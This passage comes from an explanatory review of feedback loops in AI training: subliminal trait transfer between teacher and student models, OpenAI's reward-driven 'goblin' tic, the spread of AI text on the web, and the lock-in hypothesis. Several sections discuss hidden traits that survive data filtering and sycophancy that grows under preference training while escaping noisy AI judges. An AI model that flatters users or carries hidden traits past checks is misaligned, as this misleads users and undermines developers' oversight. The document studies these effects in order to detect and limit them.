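A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies, Pythia students kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. Students may also pick up more than the exact preference, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal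 Learning* (2026) found that training on one teacher's numbers can strengthen related traits.

The subliminal learning experiments are evidence that a hidden trait can survive filtering, but they cover only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show that the trait grows over generations. Restarted loops are well suited to this kind of transfer because every generation begins from the same weights. But in Roe and colleagues' loops, where the traits were also visible in the text, most traits held steady or faded.

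Preference transfer may matter more when developers train a student on a teacher's probabilities instead of its text, a common way to make smaller models. Tang and colleagues found that training on probabilities transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. The students wrote the training text themselves, and the researchers screened out mentions of the preferred animal. A few hundred different texts, reused several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

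### What might carry over to large developers

Roe and colleagues ran their imitation experiments on models with up to 70 billion weights, but their main DPO experiments used a model with four billion. They used single-turn questions, small datasets, LoRA and two model families. The judge was a small model that gave strings of emojis top marks for luckiness. For the Nvidia trait, it scored general caution, because pessimism about one company seemed too narrow to survive many cycles. Their exact amplification rates are therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a large developer.

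The effect of sample size is more likely to carry over to large developers' training. Traits changed erratically when each generation passed a few dozen examples to the next, and held steady when it passed hundreds. Large developers use far more examples, so plain imitation should copy traits more faithfully, including unwanted ones, and avoid the accidents that caused most of the amplification in small runs.

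Planted traits may be a poor guide to the traits that developers worry about most. A model that learned to be hopeless from 16 examples can lose that trait in one restart, but restarting can't remove a bias from the original training data, because every restart returns to a model that already has it. The experiments with GPT-2 and the biographies suggest that such a bias can still grow.

Large developers also rarely pass on raw output. They select answers, use human or AI judges, and update models with new preference data. Both the theory and the DPO experiments predict growth under these conditions. Roe and colleagues single out sycophancy, exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging because people may reward all three. They recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, and suggest testing whether regular fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset would keep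 a model stable.

Developers would also need to compare each new model with both its predecessor and the original. If a trait grew by two points per round, a judge as noisy as the one in these experiments could not reliably detect the change from one round to the next, but after ten rounds the trait would have grown by 20 points.

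## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

The best-documented case of a habit growing across successive commercial models is the use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the start of the habit to GPT-5.1, or possibly earlier. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

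### A reward that favoured goblins

Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt for this personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference, but training had also encouraged the habit. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward used to teach the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same task.

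OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also describes a possible feedback loop in which rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but judged most mentions of frogs to be legitimate.

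OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about these or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and became public when OpenAI posted Codex files on GitHub. OpenAI published its explanation later that week, on April 29.

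The habit grew because a reward happened to favour "goblin" metaphors. It didn't begin as regularization, since "goblin" was a rare choice among many possible metaphors and sharpening would have made it rarer.

Later models could learn the habit from reused answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this contributed or say how many of the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's data came from a model. GPT-5.5 may also have learned the habit from the same reward, if that reward was still part of its training, or inherited it from an earlier model's weights. To measure the effect of reuse, OpenAI would have to train the model twice, changing only whether the fine-tuning data included those examples.

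### How a habit escapes its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small models. They fine-tuned models with a single system prompt on answers that always included the word "goblin", then tested them with other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with that prompt and in 51% with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit spread much less, and the rate was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others.

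Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all its others. Training that changes the default persona affects behaviour everywhere, while training under a very different persona mostly affects that persona. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread less to other prompts when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama. They also added a training penalty for changing how the model answered without a system prompt. When Llama was trained with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut its goblin mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6% without reducing them under the training prompt.

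The playful mentor result can be compatible with OpenAI's, where the habit spread from a similar persona. OpenAI reported a similar *relative* increase with and without the persona, which can still leave a large gap between the two rates. If goblin mentions rise from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of others, both rates triple, but the Nerdy rate is still 100 times as high. The training methods also differed. OpenAI rewarded the habit through reinforcement learning, while Zhao and colleagues taught it by example.

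### Why a word is easier to catch than a judgement

OpenAI could use a text search to count mentions of goblins and remove them from training data, but finding the cause still took months. A shift in judgement, such as approving of users' plans more readily, has no fixed wording to search for.

Suppose the share of answers that flatter the user doubles from 2% to 4%, and an AI judge flags 90% of these answers but also 10% of the others. The share it flags rises only from 11.6% to 13.2%, which a developer could easily attribute to a different mix of questions. If the judge has learned the same bias, it may not detect any change.

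Users are also less likely to report such a shift. People noticed the goblins because they were out of place, but flattery can be welcome. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people trust and prefer a model more. If developers train on such preferences, users will help strengthen the sycophancy.

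### People who learn a model's bias

People may also adopt a model's biases and pass them on in what they write. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these answers and, for comparison, on other sets of labels.

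| Labels used for training | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50% | 51% |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels with a slight tilt | 53% | 100% |

The classifier amplified the imbalance only when the labels were noisy. The same effect occurred with the unclear pictures of cooks, where always choosing the more likely label exaggerated an imbalance.

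Another 50 people then judged faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before they worked with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

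When the answers came from other people instead of the classifier, there was no significant change. But the other people were also less biased, answering "more sad" 55% of the time, so that comparison alone doesn't show that AI is more persuasive. Glickman and Sharot then switched the labels. In the last block, people who believed that the classifier was a person answered "more sad" 55.3% of the time, and people who believed that human answers came from an AI did so 54.6% of the time. Both the stronger bias in the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore made a difference.

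In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants then viewed these pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. They chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before viewing the pictures and 38% afterward. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

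People can learn good judgement from a model in the same way. In a task with moving dots, an algorithm that was always right reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm increased people's bias by about as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy, but they thought the biased one had influenced them less.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model can pass on a bias to people within a session, but they don't test the full loop, because Glickman and Sharot never trained a second classifier on the answers of people who had learned from the first. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. Without an AI, people's initial bias towards "more sad" disappeared with practice, so some biases may fade between sessions.

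Involving people can also preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI models balanced creativity and diversity better.

### How much model-written text is on the web

A developer who trains on web pages also trains on model output, whether or not they intend to. How strong this accidental loop can become depends partly on how much of the text was written by models. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram, a commercial detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were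 AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center notes that this is in line with its own estimate for recently dated pages, although only 10% to 15% of the pages in its samples contained a publication date.

The share is lower among all existing pages because many are older. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a major source of training text. After correcting for detectors' errors, they estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 12% on the most central websites, meaning those that many important sites link to, and 27% on the least central.

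AI-written pages also differ from other pages in ways that a new model could learn. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34) and were 33% more similar to one another in meaning. In months with more AI text, pages were more positive and more similar in meaning, but they did not have significantly more factual errors or a significantly more uniform style. The monthly correlations are weak evidence that AI changed the web as a whole, because anything else that changed steadily over the same three years would also correlate with AI's share.

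Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives a rough idea of what these shares mean. If people supply 65% of new text, a bias can grow to at most about 1.5 times the error that a model adds in one round (1/0.65). At 76%, the limit is 1.3 times. However, the formula assumes that people's own writing stays unbiased. Suppose instead that people adopt a fraction k of the model's bias. If M is the model's bias, h the human share of the text and δ the error that each model adds, the loop settles when

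(1 − h)M + hkM = M − δ

The left side is the bias of new text from models and people, and the right side is the bias of the data the model learned from. Solving for M gives δ/(h(1 − k)). In the experiment with faces, the classifier's bias was about 15 points and people moved by an average of 6 points, so k was about 0.4. With h at 65%, the limit would rise from 1.5 times the error of one round at k = 0 to 2.6 times. People in that experiment saw the classifier's answers 300 times in a row, so k is probably smaller in ordinary life.

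This calculation covers only AI text that accidentally re-enters training data through the web. Dolezal and colleagues expect such text to leave later stages of training largely unaffected, because developers mostly use newly generated data in those stages. OpenAI traced its goblins to these later stages, so removing AI text from the web data wouldn't have prevented them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

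Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that feedback loops between people and models can lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes noisy measurements and combines them with others' beliefs, giving more weight to those held confidently. People receive only the AI's beliefs, while the AI receives everyone's.

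1. The AI counts each person's confidence at a discount λ₁, and each person counts the AI's at a discount λ₂.
2. A person's confidence therefore includes some of the AI's, which already includes some of that person's own. Nobody corrects for this double counting.
3. On each round trip, the confidence that people and the AI have borrowed from each other is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.
4. If this factor is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while real measurements add to confidence only at a steady rate. New evidence soon has almost no influence.

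With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 if both discounts are above 0.1. This threshold seems low because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged people's views instead, with λ₁ at 1/100, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

The proof also shows only that the final belief won't be exactly right. If people's early errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the group could settle very close to the truth. Lock-in is more dangerous when people start with the same mistake.

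Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each simulated person held an opinion on a controversial topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had been given everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions varied at first but converged near one end of the scale. Because the same model simulated both the people and the authority, the convergence may reflect the model's own tendencies, as in other prompt chains.

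Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, grouped them into a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over time, these concepts became less diverse among GPT-4 users and more diverse among GPT-3.5 users, so there was no consistent overall trend.

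They also tested whether diversity began to fall faster when a new version of the model replaced the old one. On their main measure, it did at all three dates they could test, though the result for the last GPT-3.5 update was less consistent on other measures. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was talking, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

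Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version can differ from the old one in style, ability and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask about. Even a real drop after an update wouldn't show that the model had learned users' opinions and reinforced them.

### Why a comparison group matters

Observational data can show that a habit grew, when it grew and which users saw it most, but working out how much of the growth came from a feedback loop also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the loop.

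*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that language models and human forecasters made similar errors. The models had probably learned biases that people already had, because the correlation was already 0.87 before ChatGPT came out. The similarity alone therefore doesn't show that people had been copying AI.

The same problem affects stronger claims about successive models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound as people absorb them from models and then produce the data that train the next ones. It cites hiring experiments in which people mirrored a model's racial preferences, which support the claim that people absorb biases from models. It also cites evidence that many biases are growing with each model generation, but this is weaker support for the argument because newer models also differ in size, data and training methods.

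A bias can spread through a population even when the model never changes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses people who exchange opinions through an AI system that edits their messages with a slight slant. The slant grows as people respond to one another's edited messages. Researchers who saw opinions shift this way could mistake the effect of one fixed model for the effect of retraining.

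Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter the answers that randomly chosen users see. Either method could show whether a model changes what people believe. To test the whole feedback loop, researchers would also have to train one new model on data from people who saw the altered answers and another on data from people who didn't, then compare the models.
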